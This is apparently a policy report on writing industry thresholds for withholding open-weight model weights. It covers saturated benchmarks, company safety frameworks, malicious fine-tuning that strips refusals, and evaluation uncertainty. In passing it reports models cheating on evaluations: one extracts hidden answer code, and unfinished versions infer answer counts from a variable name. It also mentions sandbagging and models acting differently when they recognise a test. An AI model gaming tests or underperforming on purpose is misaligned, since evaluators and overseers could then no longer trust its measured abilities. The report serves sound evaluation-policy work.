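A threshold also needs a test, and a test is no longer useful for distinguishing strong models once they all score near the top. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, and Epoch declared the test saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

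ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, may not last even that long. The best score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with a version that rival developers could not use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether the test is still hard therefore depends on the tools the tester allows.

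AISI's cyber tasks come closer to measuring danger, which neither test does, but they have the same problem. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over the years, but it makes them understate what models can do, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model without the limit.

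Harder tests are possible but expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's collection. Having two specialists complete each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. METR's existing tasks measure reliably up to about 16 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, extending that limit to 32 hours would keep the tests useful for another four months.

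### The second deadline

Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by about four months according to Epoch AI, and by four to seven months on cyber tasks according to AISI. Once a hosted model reaches a dangerous level, somebody will probably publish weights of similar ability within about half a year. A standard finished after that can still stop the industry body's members from publishing more such weights, but anyone who wants that ability will probably already be able to download it.

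A standards body therefore has the time it takes models to reach the cut-off, plus the lag, to finish a standard. In the example above, the cut-off is eight times higher than the best current model. With a four-month lag, the body would have 16 months at a four-month doubling time and 25 months at a seven-month doubling time. A two-year process would finish eight months late in the first case and one month early in the second. If the best hosted model is already at the cut-off when drafting begins, the body has only the four-month lag. NERC's shortest compulsory timetable of 75 days would fit within that period, but would leave only six or seven weeks for drafting.

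The lag depends partly on what developers choose to publish, so a rule binding all of them could lengthen it. But SAFA's first evaluations will probably leave out many of the open-weight developers whose releases determine the lag, so a strict rule binding only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly change it.

The body could gain some time by monitoring models before their release. Companies have stronger models internally than the ones they have released, as thezvi stresses, so test results from those models could give early warning that a threshold is near. METR's work at Anthropic suggests this would be hard to arrange. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, and those developers would sit on an industry body's committee.

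### Capabilities do not all move at one speed

The calculations above assume steady growth that is the same for every task. There are good reasons to doubt this.

The newest measurements are the least reliable. METR has warned since May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Of the 31 tasks in that collection that take people eight hours or more, only 5 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

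METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress if they double every four months. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. GPT-5 would therefore have exceeded a three-hour threshold only on the new tasks.

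Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of early 2024 were in that easier range, which may partly explain the 89-day figure.

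Naam makes the more basic objection that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while real work is messy. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. In September he read OpenAI's data as showing no growth in this task length. The newer data show some growth, but he finds that it was far slower from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

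The same company's data look much less flat at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the company's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that some of this increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. But the lower success rate may matter more for cyberattacks, because an attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying.

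AI capabilities also vary widely by the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train on the result. Helping an untrained person make a biological weapon is much harder to check automatically, so it would be a mistake to use the doubling time for software to predict when models will cross a biological threshold.

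### Which parts age quickly

The parts of a threshold that depend on particular models and tests go out of date within months. These include the cut-off score, the named test, the tools and computing budget that testers give the model, and any list of comparable models that people can already download. AISI saw a clear jump in its results from a later version of Mythos Preview, so these details can need review even when no developer has announced a new model.

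A standard's description of the harm goes out of date slowly. Giving an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon will be as dangerous in 2029 as it is now, and published weights will still be impossible to recall. The duty to withhold weights follows from those two facts and should last about as long as they do. The list of dangers will probably need revising sooner, because new dangers can appear, though less often than new models do.

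A threshold worded to last can be hard to apply without a current test. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra thinks, based on her reading of METR's report, that the company has already crossed it, whereas Naam describes Anthropic as expecting to reach what is apparently the same threshold soon. Settling such a dispute requires up-to-date evidence, which will keep changing. If a standards body puts the harm, the duty and the tests into a single text, it may have to put the whole text through a two-year process to replace a test that lasted 14 months.

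## What should a threshold for withholding weights say?

A complete threshold has six parts. The harm scenario describes the damage and who would cause it. The level of ability is how much a model would have to contribute to that harm. The trigger evaluation tests for that ability. The cut-off is the test result at which the rule applies, and it should be set below the dangerous level to leave a safety margin. The consequence is what the developer must then do, in this case withhold the weights. The last part is a condition for lifting the restriction, without which developers would have to withhold models long after the danger has passed.

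OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has most of these parts for the company's own models. It uses two levels. A High ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical ability creates a new kind of threat. The table breaks down the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

| Part | OpenAI's High threshold |
|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Terrorists outside any government attack more often with known biological or chemical agents |
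| Level of ability | The model gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Trigger evaluation | Automated tests, then deeper studies if the result needs checking |
| Cut-off and margin | Scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level; OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound |
| Consequence | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls |
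| Condition for lifting | None for the level itself, but OpenAI may relax safeguards if another developer releases a similar model without them |

OpenAI wrote this threshold for releases of every kind, so a rule on weights would need a different consequence. It would also need a proper condition for lifting the restriction, because defenses may improve until the ability no longer does much harm. Withholding a model also prevents little if people can already download equally capable ones.

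The standard must also cover unclear results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model. If a threshold applies only to models shown to be dangerous, a developer could publish a model whose results are unclear. It is safer to make the developer show that the model falls short of the threshold. Anthropic adopted that burden of proof for its own thresholds in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

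### From acceptable risk to a level of ability

A committee that chose the level of ability by instinct would struggle to defend the choice to a developer that wants to publish. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose starting from a risk threshold, which states how likely and how severe a harm has to be before it is unacceptable. They consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it deals directly with harm. But nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model reliably enough to base each release decision on it, so the paper recommends using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

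Suppose a committee will accept an increase of 1 in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and that 20 groups a year would attempt one with a published model. Each group's chance of success can then rise by at most about 1 in 20,000. No test can measure such a small change. But the committee can ask experts which steps such groups usually fail at, and forbid members to publish a model that gives substantial help with those steps.

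Now suppose a company hosts the model behind safeguards that stop 19 of the 20 groups. The remaining group's chance could rise by 1 in 1,000 without exceeding the same limit. The company could therefore host a model that helps each attacker 20 times as much as one it could publish. This is a reason to set a separate, lower threshold for publishing weights, even if the committee accepts the same risk in both cases.

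All these figures are guesses, and a developer keen to publish could choose others. Assuming five groups instead of 20, for example, allows each group four times as much help under the same limit. The calculation can't settle the argument, but doing it requires the committee to state how much risk it accepts and what it assumes about attackers, so members can later challenge a particular assumption.

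### Outcomes, scores and proxies

The committee also has to choose whether to define the level by a real-world outcome, a test score, or a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used in training.

Training compute is the clearest of these because an auditor can check the developer's records, but a fixed compute limit goes out of date. If training efficiency tripled every year, a rate Anthropic uses in a worked example, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. A developer can also stop just short of the limit, or train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with less computation.

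A test score is almost as clear and is closer to the danger, but it may last little more than a year, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. It is also easier to manipulate than it looks, because a developer who puts little effort into elicitation will get a score below the model's real ability. OpenAI also studies whether models themselves might do worse in a safety test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging.

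In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped several fixed numbers, including a rule that testers spend 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation. A committee of rival companies will probably find it even harder than one company's board to keep up with changing tests.

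A threshold based on an outcome, such as an untrained person being able to make a biological weapon, should last longest. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes because they are "more stable and enduring" than the abilities of any particular model. A developer also cannot train a model to do well or badly on an outcome. But such a threshold is vague. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps someone, and a company planning a release next week has a reason to prefer the more lenient answer.

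Outcome wording has not always lasted, either. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research in April and July. It admitted that the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That threshold is unusually hard to apply because it depends on why AI progress is speeding up, which is harder to establish than whether a model can help make a weapon. But a committee should probably expect to correct the first version of any outcome clause within a year or two.

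A standard can combine several wordings, using training compute to decide which models need testing, an outcome to state what the rule forbids, and a test score as evidence of whether a model has reached that outcome.

### How four companies' thresholds differ

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that company policies should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in dangerous ways. The companies agree less about where the danger begins. The table compares their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, with Anthropic's two weapons thresholds labeled CB-1 and CB-2. The Google column comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

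| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | High: enables people with basic technical training to create a known threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | CB 1: low- and moderate-skill actors, medium-impact weapons. CB 2: high-skill actors, high-impact weapons |
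| Novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new agent without human help | CB-2: replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | No separate level | CB 3: speeds up a well-resourced group's work on a new biological weapon |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems, or devises new kinds of attack | No threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Makes damaging intrusions much cheaper, finds flaws that take experts a month, or enables mass fraud |

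If a model could reliably find and exploit software flaws that would take a team of experts a week to find, it would probably reach OpenAI's High level. It would fall short of Meta's scenario for automated discovery, which covers flaws that take experts at least a month on average, but it might meet Meta's scenario for cheaper intrusions. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the harm. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company belongs to the forum that reported a consensus on including cyber threats.

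The biological thresholds have a similar gap. A model could help a well-resourced team of skilled scientists produce a known, high-impact agent, yet give answers too technical for a beginner to use. Meta's CB 2 covers this case. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 concern people with basic training, and the novel-weapons thresholds do not apply because the agent is known and the scientists still do much of the work. Google DeepMind's level is limited to actors with low to medium resources. Three of the four companies could therefore currently say that the model is below their threshold, and a common standard would have to decide whether it is safe to publish.

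The consequences also differ. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the company applies the same standards to open releases, controlled access and closed models. The framework lets Meta release a High model only if safeguards reduce its risk to that of a moderate one. Few safeguards still work once weights are published, so in practice this should stop Meta from publishing the weights of most High models.

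Google DeepMind allows itself more discretion. It recommends strong security for the weights of a model that reaches a critical level, but it can waive this if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks and that the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. That exception may be sensible for one company judging its own model, but in a common standard it would let each member decide whether the rule applied.

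### Testing a model as an attacker could retrain it

Anyone can retrain published weights, so the trigger evaluation for a weights threshold has to test what a hostile user could turn the model into. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the larger gpt-oss model but not build one like it from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they retrained the model with OpenAI's own training tools, mainly using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors the ones that earn a reward.

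They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer questions from specialist datasets. Some of the training material asked it to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. They reserved a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

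Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because it removed the refusals. On a test about the stages of making a biological weapon, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3.

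Retraining hardly helped the model with cyberattacks. It had never refused these tasks, and it still performed worse than o3 after retraining. Without hints, neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which training on security puzzles did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but risky for someone attacking a live system, where failed attempts can expose the attacker.

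OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, which is what developers had usually reported for open-weight models. But it has some weaknesses as a template for an industry standard. The company that wanted to publish the model chose the attacker's budget, did the retraining and judged the result. Its training dataset was small and included no real examples of zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. The researchers also used fairly simple tools and acknowledge that other attackers might get more capability out of the model.

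They did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, although an attacker might. They have some evidence that restoring it would achieve little. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology-related data as gpt-oss, and it did no better on biology tests after its refusals were removed in the same way. But these are two different models, so the comparison cannot show how restoring the material would have changed gpt-oss.

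A larger problem is that the test measured what an attacker could do in 2025, while the weights will remain available as retraining methods and tools improve. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation effort as a lower bound on a model's capabilities and reassesses its evaluations when techniques change. A new assessment would come too late to withhold weights that had already been published.

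The safety margin therefore has to allow for future attackers as well as present ones, and nobody knows how large it should be. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024 because evaluation science was too immature to support a precise number. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment, but this works only while the company still controls the model.

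A common standard should at least set the minimum effort testers must put into drawing out a model's capabilities, known as elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation, compared with 12 whose policies explain how the company can update them. Without a common minimum, one member could spend millions of dollars retraining its model for the tests while another tested its model without retraining, and both could report that their models were below the same threshold.

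### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. The retrained gpt-oss generally scored highest, but only by a small margin. OpenAI did not retrain the other three models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

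The case for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model does little to stop an attacker if anyone can download another that is just as dangerous. Withholding it also deprives researchers and small companies of a useful model.

But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every new model is allowed to be 5% more capable than the best one already available, 15 releases can double the capability. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single large jump, so developers also need to consider absolute risk.

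One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. For its High threshold, OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, small gains add up over successive releases. But a developer would still have to withhold a model when several equally capable ones were available for download. The standard could avoid this by using the fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and considering marginal risk only when a developer asks for an exception.

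The companies already put conditions on similar exceptions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards when another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. When marginal risk plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both explicitly approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

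An industry body should add two conditions of its own. The baseline should include only models whose weights people can already download, because a hosted model can disappear from the market, as Fable 5 did for a time. It should also exclude weights that the body's members published under earlier exceptions. This exclusion would sometimes block a release that adds no danger, but it would stop members from taking turns raising the baseline.

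Even if a new model scores the same as an older one, it may be easier to retrain, cheaper to run or less likely to make things up. Any of these could help an attacker who found the older model too much trouble.

### A draft cyber threshold

A standard can put the outcome in its main text and the tests in an annex that members can replace separately. A cyber threshold might have this main text:

> A member must not publish a model's weights if an attacker who retrained the model could use it, without expert help, to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, or to carry out a complete intrusion against an organization with typical defenses, on a scale that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A member must treat a model as having this ability if it reaches the cut-off in the test annex, or if other evidence shows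 the ability despite a lower score. The restriction ends if the body finds that better defenses have removed the danger, or grants an exception because people can already download an equally dangerous model.

The scale of harm comes from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the two kinds of attack resemble Meta's scenarios. The second paragraph treats high and low scores differently because a member can undo a wrong decision to withhold weights but not a wrong decision to publish them.

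The first test annex might contain the following details. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Item | First version of the annex |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 unpublished tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours |
| Version tested | Retrained to remove refusals and improve its cyber skills, on a budget of $5 million |
| Attempts | 100 per task, with the best available tools |
| Cut-off | At least one success on 10 tasks; experts place the dangerous level at 20 |
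| Review | After six months, or when any model solves 36 tasks |

The number of attempts matters as much as the cut-off. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 51% chance of solving it at least once in 14 attempts. A developer that tested each task only once could report a low score for a model that would often succeed for an attacker who kept trying.

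Suppose that after a year every strong new model solves at least 38 of the 40 tasks, so the test is saturated. Members have to withhold all these models because they score above the cut-off. But experts may have found that some of them still fail at real attacks, in which case the rule is blocking harmless releases. The body would replace the tasks, set a new cut-off and perhaps raise the retraining budget. It would change only the annex, because members still want to prevent the harm described in the main text.

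The main text could need replacing if defenses or threats change. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for the weights of models at its cyber level, partly because automated defenses may limit the damage. If software makers began repairing flaws faster than attackers could use them, the outcome clause might no longer describe a serious danger. The clause would also need replacing if mass automated fraud became the main threat, because the draft covers only software flaws and intrusions.

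Members could also weaken the rule through the annex. Raising the cut-off from 10 tasks to 30 would let them publish much more dangerous models without changing the main text. The main text should therefore require every cut-off to stay below the level that independent experts consider dangerous, whatever procedure the body uses to amend the annex.

The body must also decide what happens if members cannot agree on a replacement test. The cautious choice is to let them publish only models that are no more capable than one that passed the last valid test. In Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition, this would give developers that want to publish their weights a reason to settle, because they would lose from delay. But companies that only host their models would lose nothing, and might gain if the delay kept an open-weight competitor off the market. The default helps only if those companies can't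 block a new test by themselves.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

Companies can already revise their thresholds quickly because they don't need anyone else's agreement. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote the commitment behind its thresholds as well as their wording.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations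 that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Another is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

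At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it need not consult the public first. It revised the policy four more times in the 134 days between the rewrite and 8 July, which is about as long as NERC's compulsory periods take for a standard that needs several ballots.

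A binding common standard would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment alone. It would also have weakened the company's reason for doing so, since its main competitors would have had the same duty. But the members could still have voted together to relax the rule, which is a real possibility when they face the same commercial pressure. The standard also would not have bound developers outside the body, and the careless competitor in Anthropic's argument could easily be one of them.

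The rewrite is also an imperfect test of a rule on weights, because Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models and the rewrite did not affect that decision. But a developer that does publish weights could similarly argue that its rivals will release a comparable model anyway.

The same standard would have slowed some useful changes. Anthropic was probably right to stop relying on fixed tests in 2024, and its May 2026 revision was meant to make the novel-weapons threshold match the danger more closely. Anthropic's board can currently use the same procedure to approve a new test method or the removal of a safety commitment. Under a two-layer standard, members could replace the test by changing the annex but would have to reopen the main text to remove the commitment.

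## Can evaluations tell reliably whether a model has crossed the threshold?

Competent testers can give the same model very different scores, even when the cut-off looks exact, such as 10 solved tasks out of 40. The scores differ partly because testers set up and mark the test differently, and partly by chance.

### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

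| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

With a cut-off of 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold by METR's usual method and above it by either of the others. Even the usual method can't reliably show which side of the threshold the model is on, because 16 hours lies well inside its interval. The middle row's interval is so wide because METR had no data on several of the long tasks once it left out the cheating attempts. The model's rank also depends on the method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

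METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgment was probably right, but another group could have read the same evidence differently.

The best way to count cheating depends on the danger being tested. In a test of long software projects, a stolen answer is poor evidence that the model could have done the work. In a cyber test, breaking into the marking software is itself a cyber skill, so counting it as a failure may understate the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder case. Testers gave Astra the details of a known flaw in V8, a JavaScript engine, and asked for a working exploit. Astra failed, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to take control.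 This would work against a target that had not installed its updates, but it is weak evidence that the model can exploit unfamiliar flaws. A test annex has to state how to count such results before anyone sees them.

The software around a model can affect its score even more than the marking does. Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses, the programs that pass the puzzles to the model and return its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

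It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses carelessly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with labels. The standard harness is better for ranking models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant to a weights threshold because attackers can choose their own software.

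Refusals cause a similar problem. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a cut-off of 80%. Astra scored 38 out of 60 (63%), but its score rises to 54 (90%) if OpenAI counts refusals and evasive answers as successes. Leaving out those 16 questions would give 38 out of 44 (86%). Astra is below the cut-off on its raw score but above it after either adjustment. Testing a version retrained not to refuse would avoid the need to guess the missing answers.

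The cut-off for a test can be as uncertain as a model's score on it. OpenAI acknowledged that setting cut-offs for three new tests of biological design was difficult. It chose preliminary numbers after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also used a statistical baseline. OpenAI is retiring an older test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name how many correct answers each question had.

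### Three successes in ten attempts

Even when everyone agrees on the set-up, the results of a small number of attempts depend a lot on chance. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

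Suppose a standard required a developer to withhold the weights of any model that would finish this attack more than half the time. The first version seems to be below that cut-off and the second above it, but neither result shows which side the model is on, because the exact 95% intervals for both results contain 50%. The interval for the first result runs from 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times in ten attempts about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times about equally rarely. The interval for the second result runs from 26% to 88%.

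Ten attempts are also too few to show that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the later version also finished a second simulated network that the earlier one had never finished. GPT-5.5's success count on The Last Ones also rose, from 2 of 10 in the round covered by Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in AISI's later post.

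Running more attempts narrows the interval, but slowly. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of 21% to 40%, which puts the model clearly below the cut-off. Sixty in 100 would give an interval from just under 50% to 70%, which is still borderline. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, so 100 attempts could use 10 billion. AISI has released a tool, described in its list of posts, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops once they are precise enough. A similar tool could save an industry body money, but the body would need to fix the stopping rule in advance so that a developer couldn't stop as soon as the score looked favorable.

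Testing against a different cut-off might take fewer attempts. Attackers can keep trying, so the standard could apply to any model that can complete the attack at all, in which case three successes would be more than enough to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

Repeating a test cannot show how a model would perform under conditions the test leaves out. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also understate the model's ability, because performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

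### Novices in a real laboratory

Biology tests mostly consist of questions on a screen, but the danger lies in what people do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured laboratory performance directly. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

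The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial gives reason to doubt that a high benchmark score means a novice can do the work with a model's help. The models had done very well on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the models may still have helped. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models either greatly hindering or greatly helping participants.

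The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI help made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People using AI also reached 21 of the 22 monitored steps in the procedures more often. If a standard forbade publishing any model that doubled a novice's chance of success, this trial could not show whether the models had crossed that line.

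The trial is even less suited to estimating the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

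The work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. The newest model had joined the trial four days before the work ended, so it was already six months old by the paper's date. A committee could not wait that long before every release. It could use occasional trials to check whether its quicker tests predict what people can do, and move the cut-offs if the tests do not. In its assessment of Astra, OpenAI treats the model as High in biology as a precaution but says laboratory studies may change that conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, so a new industry body could plausibly pay for more.

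Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so the safety margin has to allow for some ability the test did not reveal.

### What to do with an unclear result

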